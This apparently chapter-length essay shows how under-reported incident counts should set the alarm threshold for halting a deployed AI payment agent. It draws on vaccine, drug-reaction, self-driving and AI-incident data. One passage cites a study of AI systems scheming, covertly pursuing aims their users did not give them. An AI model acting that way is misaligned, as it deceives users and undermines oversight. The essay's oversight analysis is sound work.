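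The fraction of cases reported to VAERS varies, even for a single vaccine. After the HPV vaccine, VAERS received 24% of the anaphylaxis cases and 64% of the Guillain-Barré cases. An operator who measures how often staff report misdirected payments therefore learns little about how often they report leaked bank statements.

The design also has weaknesses. The reports come from the whole country, but the cases come from members of particular health plans, who may be healthier or older than the general population, or may see doctors more often. Severe reactions are rare, so a Datalink study may include only a handful of cases. With nine cases, the typical error from chance alone is three cases, or a third. For Guillain-Barré after the pandemic vaccine, the estimate ranges from 15% to 55%, depending on which study the case count comes from.

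False reports also make the ratio too high if reviewers fail to remove them. It then equals the reporting fraction plus the false-report rate divided by the failure rate. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports of drug reactions with hospital admissions for the same kinds of reaction. Across 20 kinds, the ratio of reports to admissions ran from 0 to 130%, and for fatal reactions from 7% to 168%. No more than 100% of cases can be reported, so the two sources must have counted different things wherever the ratio exceeded 100%. The same mismatch could be present at a ratio of 40%, but it couldn't be detected from the ratio alone.

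Neither American source establishes that a vaccine caused an illness, since some people would have fallen ill anyway. The ratio can still estimate the share of true side effects that get reported, if people report coincidental illnesses about as readily as those the vaccine caused. They may not, particularly when an illness begins weeks after the injection.

Most drug reactions reach the authorities even less often. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share reported was 6%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 2% to 18%. An operator who borrows the higher vaccine figures is therefore being rather optimistic about how much people report.

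### What pushes the count up or down

On average, people report severe failures more readily than mild ones, but severe failures can go unreported too. In five of the review's general-practice studies, 95% of all reactions went unreported, against 80% of the serious ones. In five hospital studies, though, the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening disease in which the skin comes away in sheets. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. In two small Australian studies, hospital staff had reported 47.5% of anaphylaxis cases and 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

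When severe failures are more likely to be reported, incident reports understate the number of failures but overstate the share that are severe. Suppose the payment agent fails 50 times in a million invoices, causing 5 large losses and 45 small ones. Staff report 4 of the large losses and 6 of the small ones, so the overall reporting fraction is 0.2. An operator who multiplies both counts by five gets the right total, 50, but counts 20 large losses instead of 5 and so greatly overestimates the harm. Using a separate reporting fraction for each level of severity corrects this error. Dividing 4 by 0.8 gives 5 large losses, and dividing 6 by 0.133 gives 45 small ones. Edwards and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, where an analysis must let sensitivity and specificity differ between groups if the errors do.

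Some harms develop gradually, with no single event that would prompt someone to file a report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, drew on three public collections that rely mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources. These sources are more likely to cover sudden, alarming events. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot rarely produces anything to report, so incident counts will understate this kind of harm however diligent the reporters are.

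Publicity, a new duty to report or an organised search for cases can raise the reporting fraction without any change in the failure rate. This is called *stimulated reporting*. VAERS captured 13% of anaphylaxis cases after seasonal influenza vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic vaccine, when the public and doctors were paying much closer attention. That attention is the most likely explanation for most of the gap, though errors in the separate estimates of how often the reaction occurs after each vaccine could account for some of it. If the same thing happened to an agent with 50 failures per million invoices, reports would rise from 6.5 per million to 38. An operator who still assumed a reporting fraction of 13% would conclude that the agent now failed 292 times per million.

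In March 2013, reports of two syndromes in Japanese girls who had received the HPV vaccine drew attention around the world. *Change Point Analysis for Detecting Vaccine Safety Signals* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2021) found that South Korean reports of fainting or dizziness after the same vaccine averaged 3.2 per quarter until the second quarter of 2013 and then rose to 12. European regulators investigated the two syndromes and did not find adequate evidence that the vaccine caused them.

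You and colleagues counted reports without dividing by doses, so more vaccinations could explain part of the rise. They found no significant change in the percentage of reports that concerned these symptoms, which is consistent with the public having begun to report more of everything. But the data included only 155 reports of fainting or dizziness, so they could have missed a modest change. The extra reports may have described real side effects that people would previously have ignored, which would mean the reporting fraction rose, or faints that had nothing to do with the vaccine, which would mean the false-report rate rose. An operator can't tell these apart from the counts alone and would have to investigate individual reports.

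Incident counts also depend on public interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an AI incident index for insurance, notes that public attention brings more incidents into the AI Incident Database, while incidents get less press coverage as they become routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the count could fall simply because journalists have lost interest.

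Wrong attribution can lower the reporting fraction or add false reports, and reporting rules that ignore fault can add many more. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) began with 615 crash reports that companies had filed with California and kept the 322 in which the car was driving itself and exactly two vehicles were involved. The 293 excluded reports could still include clear failures, such as a self-driving car hitting a wall on its own, and the other driver may have caused some of the 322 crashes that remained. The total of 615 is therefore not a count of mistakes by self-driving systems.

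Duplicate reports inflate the count, sometimes enormously. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a news-based collection run by the OECD, for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that discussed the problem in general, three individual cases were left. Official systems have far fewer such entries, though a study by You and colleagues started with 2,468 Korean reports about the HPV vaccine and had 2,229 after removing follow-ups and errors. An analyst should remove duplicates before using the reporting formula, because they are neither missed failures nor false reports, and a single widely discussed failure can produce dozens.

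Reporting delays make the latest count too low and can make a later one too high. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla filed them. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. It had sent many of the late reports in a single batch. Counting reports by arrival date would therefore show a quiet period followed by a surge, even if the crash rate had been steady. Counting by crash date removes the surge but still misses crashes the company hasn't yet reported.

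### News reports against a mandatory register

Since so many biases act at once, it is useful to check how well a public AI incident database tracks events overall. This is possible for self-driving cars in California, where companies testing them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database, whose entries come largely from the news.

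The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. In the years for which both sources had data, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

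The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, separately for each source. The phases ran from no known incidents through rapid growth to a stable and well-controlled level, and depended on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

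Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the phase for no known incidents. California had at least one collision every month, so the two sources could not match in those months. The percentages also need checking, because the paper counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, and there are only 74. The correlation doesn't depend on the phases, but it is nearly as discouraging. A regulator who watched only the news-based count would have had almost no idea whether collisions were rising or falling.

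Reading the incidents worked better than counting them. The researchers used the database and their knowledge of the industry to identify Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's departure after its accident in October 2023. A statistical search of the California data found a change in mid-2023, probably connected with Cruise, but the same search of the database did not find it.

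This success is weaker than it may seem, because the readers were the researchers themselves, who already knew what had happened to Cruise. They did not test an independent panel. To interpret the incidents, they assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the count mostly reflect how much the cars drive. They accept that this identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. But an operator deciding whether to halt a system needs to know if the risk has grown, and can't start by assuming it hasn't. The researchers also set aside Tesla crashes and concentrated on California for the expert reading. If the statistical comparison included crashes that California's register would never contain, that may explain part of the mismatch.

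Press attention also varies from company to company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In its data, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. The count alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's systems fail more often, have more users, or get more attention from journalists.

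### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of exposures, so even a perfect count of failures is not enough to calculate it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or use may have doubled.

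The chatbot example shows how misleading a count can be. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 2 for 2024. They then estimated the true numbers from survey data, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI. By their estimates, American users sought support over suicide or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful responses therefore increased by about 70%, while database entries increased sixfold, and the rate of harmful responses fell from 60% to 33%.

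The direction of that change is less certain than the figures suggest. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use was growing while the chatbots became safer per conversation, and a 32% probability that the trends were too unclear to classify. Both estimates use the same numbers of users and the same share of them in distress, so the improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models' replies, which Mengesha and colleagues also applied to every other company's chatbots. It seems safe to conclude that the database misses nearly all such conversations, since twelve entries against 4 million is about three per million, far below any reporting fraction measured for vaccines.

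Incident rates sometimes have no agreed denominator. Santoro gives three possible denominators for AI in hospitals, which would produce very different rates from the same number of injuries. The first is every model output, although a single hospital stay can generate hundreds that no doctor sees. The second is every decision in which a doctor responds to an AI recommendation, but most hospital records do not currently identify these decisions. The third is every patient visit in which an AI system was active, which is the easiest to estimate but treats a trivial use the same as a decisive one.

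Choosing a denominator for a decision to halt is simpler than Santoro suggests, because the operator has to compare the system with its fallback. The denominator should be something that both of them do. The payment agent may call its language model 20 times per invoice, so 50 failures per million invoices are 2.5 per million calls. But the clerks make no calls, so a rate per call can't be compared with theirs. In a hospital, the denominator would be clinical decisions, which doctors make with or without AI.

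Where nobody records exposures, researchers use substitutes. To study deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the software site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. Stars reflect interest in a program but not how many deepfakes each person makes with it. Even good mileage data may not show whether risk has changed. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was flat while the number per million miles fell. The paper takes this as a sign that growing use, not growing risk, explains the incidents. But chance could easily have produced the fall, so the data do not show that the cars became safer.

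The denominator problem affects driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, even though Santoro describes self-driving cars as the one area of AI where it largely does not exist. Tesla's filings for May 2026 list 207 crashes involving these systems, more than in all of 2021, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, then counted 236 for July. But Tesla's fleet has also grown, and the company does not publish mileage figures that outsiders can check, so neither count shows whether the systems had become more dangerous.

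The mandatory reports also have gaps. Artvoice, a small outlet, reports that Tesla blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Readers of the public file therefore can't tell which of Tesla's two systems was on, and often can't confirm how bad the crash was. Lambert found four fatal crashes in the July data that the public had never connected with either system, and in November *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more. These deaths were in the regulator's files, but a database that depends on news coverage would not have linked them to the software.

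Tesla also accounts for 85% of all crash reports about driver-assistance systems. As Lin and colleagues point out, companies differ in how much they can find out about crashes, so a company whose cars send back crash data automatically may report more because it learns of more. Measuring the fraction of crashes that companies report would still require an independent search for crashes, like the Datalink's search for illnesses, and then a check of how many the companies had reported.

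### A reporting range for the payment agent

Nobody has measured the reporting fraction for AI agents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for cases of AI systems scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their users had not given them. It concludes that scheming is almost certainly more common than its data suggest, but that nobody can say by how much without the developers' internal monitoring data. Users may not recognise scheming when they see it, and employees may not be free to share what they have seen.

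The payment example therefore assumes that the company hears of 13% to 76% of the agent's failures, which is the range for anaphylaxis reports in VAERS. The true share may well be lower than 13%, because anaphylaxis is sudden, frightening and soon follows a memorable injection, whereas a misdirected payment looks like any other until a supplier complains. But suppliers want their money, and a company that checks its accounts carefully may find most of the missing payments, even if it doesn't always attribute them to the agent.

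If all ten reports are true, the agent fails about 13 times per million invoices at a reporting fraction of 76%, and about 77 times at 13%. At the 6% typical of drug reactions, it would fail 167 times. So even before allowing for chance, the failure rate could be less than half the break-even rate of 30 per million or more than twice that rate. If an investigation finds that three of the ten reports are false, the range becomes 9 to 54 per million, which still includes the break-even rate.

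## How reporting bias changes the number of reports that should trigger a halt

However few failures people report, the payment agent's break-even rate stays at 30 per million invoices. Reporting bias changes how many reports an agent with that failure rate would produce, and so it changes the alarm count:

alarm count = exposures × (reporting fraction × break-even failure rate + false-report rate).

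The right-hand side is the average number of reports to expect from a system at break-even, where the agent and the clerks cost the same. The operator halts at the first whole number above it. Over a million invoices, with every failure reported and no false reports, the formula gives 30, so the operator halts at 31.

The number of reports that triggers a halt has to grow with use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving cars in the United States drove about 3.3 times as many miles in 2025 as in 2024, while incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The number of incidents nearly doubled even though the rate fell by more than 40%, so a regulator with a fixed threshold might have halted the cars. The mileage is uncertain, and a 10% error in it changes the threshold by 10%. Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator,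 using two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%.

### Alarm counts for the payment agent

The formula assumes a standard model of under-reporting. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes this model, in which failures follow a Poisson distribution and each failure has the same chance of being reported. Reports then also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average equal to the average number of failures times the reporting fraction.

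The payment company's reporting fraction is between 0.13 and 0.76. At the midpoint, 0.445, an agent at break-even would produce 0.445 × 30 = 13.35 reports per million invoices, so the operator should halt at 14. An operator who assumed complete reporting would wait for 31. The count would average 31 only when the agent was failing about 70 times per million invoices, and the agent would then cost $2 million more per million invoices than the clerks.

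These figures need a prior because the operator compares the break-even rate with an expected failure rate. They use a *near-flat prior*, which gives every doubling of the failure rate the same probability, so a rate between 10 and 20 per million is as likely as one between 20 and 40. With this prior and a known reporting fraction, the expected failure rate is the number of reports divided by the product of the reporting fraction and the number of exposures. That rate is 29 failures per million for 13 reports and 31 for 14.

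The operator doesn't know that the reporting fraction is 0.445, though, and using the midpoint sets the alarm count too high. Each report stands for 1 ÷ *r* failures, which is 7.7 failures at a reporting fraction of 0.13, 1.3 at 0.76 and 2.25 at the midpoint. If the two ends of the range were equally likely, a report would stand for 4.5 failures on average, twice the midpoint figure, because the low end raises the average far more than the high end lowers it. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is

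ln(0.76 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.76 − 0.13) = 2.80.

Dividing 30 by 2.80 gives 10.7, so the operator should halt at 11 reports.

The company's ten reports imply 28 failures per million invoices, just below the break-even rate. The agent is still expected to save $100,000 per million invoices compared with the clerks, but that margin is uncomfortably small. If the range of reporting fractions started at 0.06, the median for drug reactions, each report would represent 3.6 failures on average, the alarm count would fall to 9, and the operator should already have halted. If the range started at zero, the average would be infinite and a single report would be enough to trigger a halt. The decision therefore depends mainly on the lowest reporting fraction that the operator takes seriously. An operator who can name a range but can't say how likely each value is can't calculate an average, and needs a different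 kind of rule.

False reports raise the alarm count. If five arrive per million invoices and the reporting fraction is 0.445, the formula gives 13.35 + 5 = 18.35, so the alarm count rises from 14 to 19. The number of false reports doesn't fall when people report fewer real failures. At a reporting fraction of 0.13, the alarm count would rise from 4 to 9, and more than half the reports about an agent at break-even would be false.

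### Where the reporting fraction can come from

Analysts can't work out the reporting fraction from reports alone, so they sometimes add other data, such as one variable that affects how often events happen and another that affects how often people report them. In simulations with 50 data points each, Brennan and colleagues found that this method could not reliably determine even whether reporting rose or fell with the second variable. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) estimates the reporting fraction together with the true count, but such a model still needs information from outside the reports.

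The clerks' record may help estimate the reporting fraction. Suppose an audit found that clerks make 10 mistakes per million invoices, and that these used to produce four reports. Their reporting fraction is then 0.4. An agent at break-even fails three times as often, or 30 times per million invoices. At the same reporting fraction, it should produce 12 reports, so the operator should halt it at 13.

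This assumes that staff report the agent's failures as readily as a colleague's, but they may be keener to report a machine's. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) deals with a similar problem in using individual reports to find groups of people whom a system harms more than others. Suppose one group files 1.75 times its share of the reports. If its ratio of reports to harms is at most 25% above the average, the group must suffer harm at no less than 1.4 times the average rate. If the company's staff were similarly at most 25% more likely to report the agent's failures than a colleague's, the reporting fraction for the agent would be between 0.4 and 0.5, and the alarm count between 13 and 16.

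Duplicate reports can also help estimate the reporting fraction, although the operator has to remove them before counting failures. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the first report to establish that an incident exists and later reports of the same incident to estimate how fast people report. Suppose people can notice a bad payment for a month, and that in the month after a first report another 0.5 reports arrive on average. The chance that a bad payment goes the whole month without a report is then e^−0.5, or 61%, so the reporting fraction is 39%. For payments this is probably too high, because duplicates come only from failures that somebody has noticed and can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody notices. People may also stop reporting a payment once they hear that a colleague already has, which would make the estimate too low.

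### What correcting the count cannot restore

At a reporting fraction of 0.13, the alarm count is 4. Four reports imply about 31 failures, but they are much weaker evidence than 31 reports would be. This is because, for a given true rate and reporting fraction, the number of unreported events follows a Poisson distribution that is independent of the number reported (*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, 2024). The operator can correct for the average number of missing reports but can't recover what they would have revealed about this particular agent.

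The table compares two agents, one that fails at twice the break-even rate and one that fails at half the break-even rate. It assumes that the operator checks the count once, after a million invoices, knows the reporting fraction, and receives no false reports.

| Reporting fraction | Alarm count | Chance of keeping an agent that fails 60 times per million | Chance of halting an agent that fails 15 times per million |
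|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 0.445 | 14 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.13 | 4 | 4.8% | 13.4% |

When few incidents are reported, the operator halts the better agent about one time in seven, even with the right alarm count, whereas with full reporting the operator would almost never confuse these two agents. Checking the count every week instead of once would make false halts even more common.

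Raising the alarm count from 4 to 6 would cut the chance of halting the better agent from 13.4% to 1.5%, but it would raise the chance of keeping the worse one from 4.8% to 21%. Over the next million invoices, wrongly keeping the worse agent wastes $1.5 million and wrongly halting the better one wastes $750,000. If the two agents are equally likely, the average waste is lowest with an alarm count of 4, at $87,000. It is $128,000 with 3, $102,000 with 5 and $163,000 with 6. Under full reporting, it would be about $85, so the company should be willing to spend a good deal on better reporting.

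Waiting for more invoices would also work, but slowly. At a reporting fraction of 0.13, it takes 7.7 million invoices to provide as much evidence as one million would with full reporting. If the agent fails 60 times per million invoices, having it process the extra 6.7 million would cost the company about $10 million more than having the clerks do it.

Subtracting false reports has the same limitation. With five false reports per million and a reporting fraction of 0.445, the alarm count of 19 is right on average, but the number of false reports varies randomly, so both error rates rise. The chance of halting the better agent goes from 0.9% to 3.0%, and the chance of keeping the worse one goes from 0.3% to 0.6%. Investigating each report and discarding the false ones would bring the alarm count back to 14 and lower the error rates again.

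### How thin reporting strengthens the prior

So far the prior has had almost no influence. Suppose instead that the operator has good reason to think the agent is sound, and expresses this as a prior worth 200,000 tasks at 15 failures per million. This is equivalent to having already checked 200,000 invoices thoroughly and found three failures. After a million more invoices, the expected failure rate per million is

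(3 + reports) ÷ (0.2 + reporting fraction).

At a reporting fraction of 0.13, four reports give an expected rate of 21 per million, so the operator should keep the agent running. The expected rate passes 30 per million only at seven reports, so the number of reports that should trigger a halt rises from four to seven.

The prior reflects three failures in 200,000 invoices, whereas the break-even failure rate would have produced six. It therefore adds three reports to the number needed to trigger a halt, regardless of what fraction of failures is reported. This matters little with full reporting, where the number rises from 31 to 34, but it nearly doubles the number when few failures are reported.

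Insurers call the share of an estimate that comes from a customer's own record its *credibility weight*. The reports on the payment agent would get a weight of 83% with full reporting and 39% at a reporting fraction of 0.13. Low weights are common even with a lot of data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) analysed 648 crashes involving Waymo's cars over 116 million miles in four American cities. Each city's own record got a weight of 12% to 46%, and the rest of the estimate came from the average across cities.

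Whoever chooses the prior therefore has a lot of influence over when to halt if few failures are reported. A pessimist who also gives the prior a weight of 200,000 tasks, but expects 45 failures per million, would subtract three reports from the halting threshold, while the optimist adds three. With full reporting, the pessimist halts at 28 reports and the optimist at 34. At a reporting fraction of 0.13, the pessimist halts at the first report and the optimist at the seventh.

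Two priors can both seem neutral and still give different alarm counts. The near-flat prior seems neutral, and so does one that treats every failure rate as equally likely, which makes a rate between 1,000 and 2,000 per million ten times as probable as one between 100 and 200. Because this second prior favours high failure rates, it also favours low reporting fractions as the explanation for a modest number of reports. When the reporting fraction is uncertain between 0.13 and 0.76, using the second prior lowers the alarm count from 11 to 8. The company has ten reports, so an analyst using the second prior would advise a halt and an analyst using the near-flat prior would not, even if both believed they had assumed nothing.

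The company that runs the agent has an interest in an optimistic prior. deVadoss studies a related conflict, in which a company tells an auditor what mix of tasks its system will face and can pass the audit more easily by exaggerating the share of easy ones. deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the real one. Except in special cases, no finite penalty makes complete honesty the company's best strategy, but making the penalty a hundred times larger reduces the guaranteed upper limit on the hidden failure rate to a tenth of its previous value. A regulator could similarly penalise optimistic priors if later audits revealed the true failure rate.

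A simpler safeguard is for a regulator or an independent auditor to set the prior before any reports arrive, and to give it only as much weight as the tests behind it support. Three failures in 200,000 independently checked invoices would justify the optimist's prior, but a company's confidence in its product would not. The company's test data should still count, since the company often knows the system best, but the auditor should be able to check how it collected the data. Tests of an older version should count for less because, as Jang notes about Waymo, a software release can change the risk overnight.

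Fixing the prior early also stops people from adjusting it until they like the answer. Jang began with a common default prior, found that it gave predictions for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude, and replaced it with a narrower one. That is reasonable when setting insurance prices, but someone deciding whether to halt a system shouldn't be able to change the prior after seeing which decision it leads to. If the number of reports falls between an optimist's alarm count and a pessimist's, the operator should say so and look for better evidence.

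### Should poor data make an operator more or less willing to halt?

When many failures go unreported, each report may represent several failures, which gives the operator some reason to halt after fewer reports. But a handful of reports can be unreliable, which is also some reason to wait for more.

When people report a smaller share of failures, the operator should halt the system after fewer reports, under both the near-flat prior and the optimist's.

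An operator is right to be wary of halting on weak data when credible evidence shows that the system is sound. With the optimist's prior, the operator halts at 34 reports under full reporting, which imply 34 failures per million. At a reporting fraction of 0.13, the operator halts at seven reports, which imply 54 failures per million. The implied failure rate has to be higher to outweigh the earlier tests because the reports contain less information. If the earlier tests had suggested a bad system, the same reasoning would call for an earlier halt. Without any earlier evidence, noise alone would be no reason to move the alarm count from 4.

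Reports that arrive in clumps also contain less information than the same number of independent reports. The same is true of similar prompts in AI test suites. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of ten, and results within each family have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides only about as much information as half as many independent prompts. Similarly, an operator may learn little from ten reports caused by one faulty update about how the agent will behave after a repair, and should then give earlier evidence more weight.

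False reports raise the number of reports to expect from a system at break-even, so they also raise the number that should trigger a halt. Under-reporting lowers both numbers, but enough false reports can outweigh it. At a reporting fraction of 0.445, the alarm count returns to 31 or above once there are about 17 false reports per million invoices. An operator who calls the data "noisy" should therefore find out whether they contain false reports or too few true ones.

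### Weighting reports by harm

The calculations so far treat every failure as equally harmful and equally likely to be reported. But people are more likely to report serious road crashes than minor ones, according to the National Academies, much as they are with drug reactions. A telephone survey commissioned by NHTSA and completed in 2010 estimated that about 30% of American crashes go unreported to the police, most of them crashes that only damage property. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates that 77% of vehicles in rear-end crashes without injuries go unreported, compared with an earlier estimate of 60% for all injury-free crashes. The method infers the missing crashes from the shortage of low-speed impacts in the data, so the 77% depends on assumptions about what the unreported crashes look like.

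When reporting varies with severity, the operator can give each report a weight:

weight of a report = average harm of that kind of failure ÷ its reporting fraction.

The operator then adds up the weights and compares the total with the harm at break-even, which is $1.5 million per million invoices for the payment agent.

Suppose, as before, that people report 80% of large losses and 13.3% of small ones, and that a large loss averages $320,000 and a small one $20,000. A report of a large loss then has a weight of $400,000, and a report of a small one $150,000. If the ten reports on file describe four large losses and six small ones, their weights total $2.5 million and the operator should halt. Four reports of large losses would be enough on their own, as would eleven reports of small ones.

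A large loss does 16 times the harm of a small one, but a report of a large loss should count less than three times as much as a report of a small one, because each reported small loss stands for many others that nobody reported. An operator who used the overall reporting fraction of 0.2 for both kinds of loss would estimate the harm at $7 million and would halt after a single report of a large loss.

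A report's weight should reflect the average harm from that kind of failure, not the harm in that particular case. A bank may block one misdirected payment and miss the next, though the agent made the same mistake both times. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates expected loss as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the average severity of that harm. If the bank blocks half of all misdirected payments, each report of one should carry half the harm of a completed payment, whether or not the bank blocked that payment.

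Srivastava and Sah's main example shows how easily one disaster can distort an estimate of the chance of failure. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a faulty software release. Srivastava and Sah compare this loss with an assumed maximum of $500 million, allow for the level of automation, and conclude that the release had a 98% chance of failing. A single loss can't establish that, because a release with a 1% chance of failing could have lost the same amount.

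Reporting also depends on how visible a harm is, as well as how severe. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines how people brought AI incidents to an end, notes that public harms such as deepfakes and misinformation are more likely to reach an incident database than quieter failures. A leaked medical record can be serious and still go unnoticed. If people report only 1% of such leaks, each report gets a weight of 100 times the average harm, and a small error in the 1% estimate can decide whether the operator halts. Searching for leaks directly would be better than relying on such a weight.

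### When the first report is enough

Early in a deployment, a single report can justify a halt, although halting at the first confirmed failure is far too strict after a million invoices. Suppose the agent has processed only 100,000 invoices and the reporting fraction is 0.13. An agent at break-even would have produced 0.39 reports on average. The first whole number above 0.39 is 1, so with a near-flat prior the operator should halt at the first report, which implies about 77 failures per million invoices.

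In general, the first report should trigger a halt if a system at break-even would, on average, have produced fewer than one report by then. This remains true for longer when fewer incidents are reported. For the payment agent, it holds for the first 33,000 invoices if every incident is reported, and for about the first 256,000 if only 13% are.

The rule applies to a new system about which little is known. With the optimist's prior, the alarm count after 100,000 invoices would be 4. The operator should also check whether the report is true, because checking one report costs far less than moving all the work to the clerks. If five false reports arrive per million invoices, the first report about an agent at break-even is more likely false than true.

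Even when one report can justify a halt, receiving no reports is weaker evidence in the other direction. After 100,000 invoices at a reporting fraction of 0.13, an agent that fails 60 times per million has a 46% chance of having produced no reports, and one that fails 15 times per million has an 82% chance. An operator who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give the worse agent a 36% chance after receiving no reports, and a 69% chance after receiving exactly one.

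The difference grows as failures become rarer. Kaur compares a model that misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts with one that misbehaves on 0.05%. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from the worse model as from the better one, while a run with one harmful output is 1.54 times as likely. For still rarer failures, the first ratio approaches 1, where a clean run would provide no evidence either way, and the second approaches 2.

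A lack of reports can eventually be evidence that the failure rate is below break-even, but this takes longer when fewer failures are reported. If every failure were reported, 100,000 invoices without a report would rule out the break-even rate with 95% confidence. At a reporting fraction of 0.13, it would take about 770,000. After only 100,000 invoices without a report at that fraction, the agent could still be failing 230 times per million, nearly eight times the break-even rate.

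Even these figures depend on the operator knowing the reporting fraction. A lack of reports could also mean that staff don't know where to send them, or that the form doesn't work. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* treats a period without known incidents as "absence of evidence", since people may have failed to detect or report them. The near-flat prior doesn't help, because with no reports it gives an expected failure rate of zero, which is implausible for a new agent. Until reports arrive, the operator has to rely on tests or on checking a sample of the payments directly.

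## Deciding when the reporting fraction can only be bounded

An operator who can only give a range for the reporting fraction can't average over it. For the payment company, a range of 13% to 76% means that ten reports per million invoices imply anywhere from 13 to 77 failures. The break-even rate of 30 lies within that range, so either halting or continuing could be wrong.

### Why more reports don't settle the matter

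Economists call this situation *partial identification*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a quantity as partially identified when the data and believable assumptions confine it to a range but not a single value. As with bias, only better data can reduce the uncertainty, not more data of the same kind.

Missing records are the simplest case. Suppose an auditor samples payments and finds that 20% have no surviving record, while 1% of the others went to the wrong place. The share of the whole sample that went wrong is between 0.8%, if all the unrecorded payments were correct, and 20.8%, if none were. A sample ten times as large would have ten times as many missing records, so the range would still be 20 percentage points wide.

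An agent with more incident reports may have fewer failures, because the fraction of failures that staff report can differ between companies. A sound agent that fails 15 times per million invoices, in a company where staff report 76% of failures, produces 11.4 reports per million on average. A bad agent that fails 60 times per million, in a company where staff report 13%, produces 7.8. After 100 million invoices the totals would be about 1,140 and 780. That difference is too large to be chance, but anyone who didn't know the reporting fractions would pick the wrong agent to halt.

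The payment company's range narrows as more data reduces sampling noise. Using a 95% interval for the reported rate, ten reports in the first million invoices imply 6 to 141 failures per million, and 1,000 reports in 100 million invoices imply 12 to 82. If the reported rate stays at ten per million, more data cannot narrow the range beyond 13 to 77.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most of the uncertainty about infections was of this kind. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated bounds on the number of infections because official counts left out untested people and the tests were sometimes wrong. A follow-up, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), reported standard errors less than a hundredth the size of the estimated bounds, so sampling error added little to the uncertainty.

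An operator can narrow the range of possible failure rates by making stronger assumptions about the reporting fraction. With no assumption, ten true reports imply at least ten failures per million and give no useful upper limit. Assuming that staff report 6% to 76% of failures gives a range of 13 to 167 per million, and assuming they report exactly 44.5% gives a single estimate of 22. Stronger assumptions also make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". With an estimate of 22, the operator would keep the agent running, but only because the assumption rules out the higher failure rates at which it should stop.

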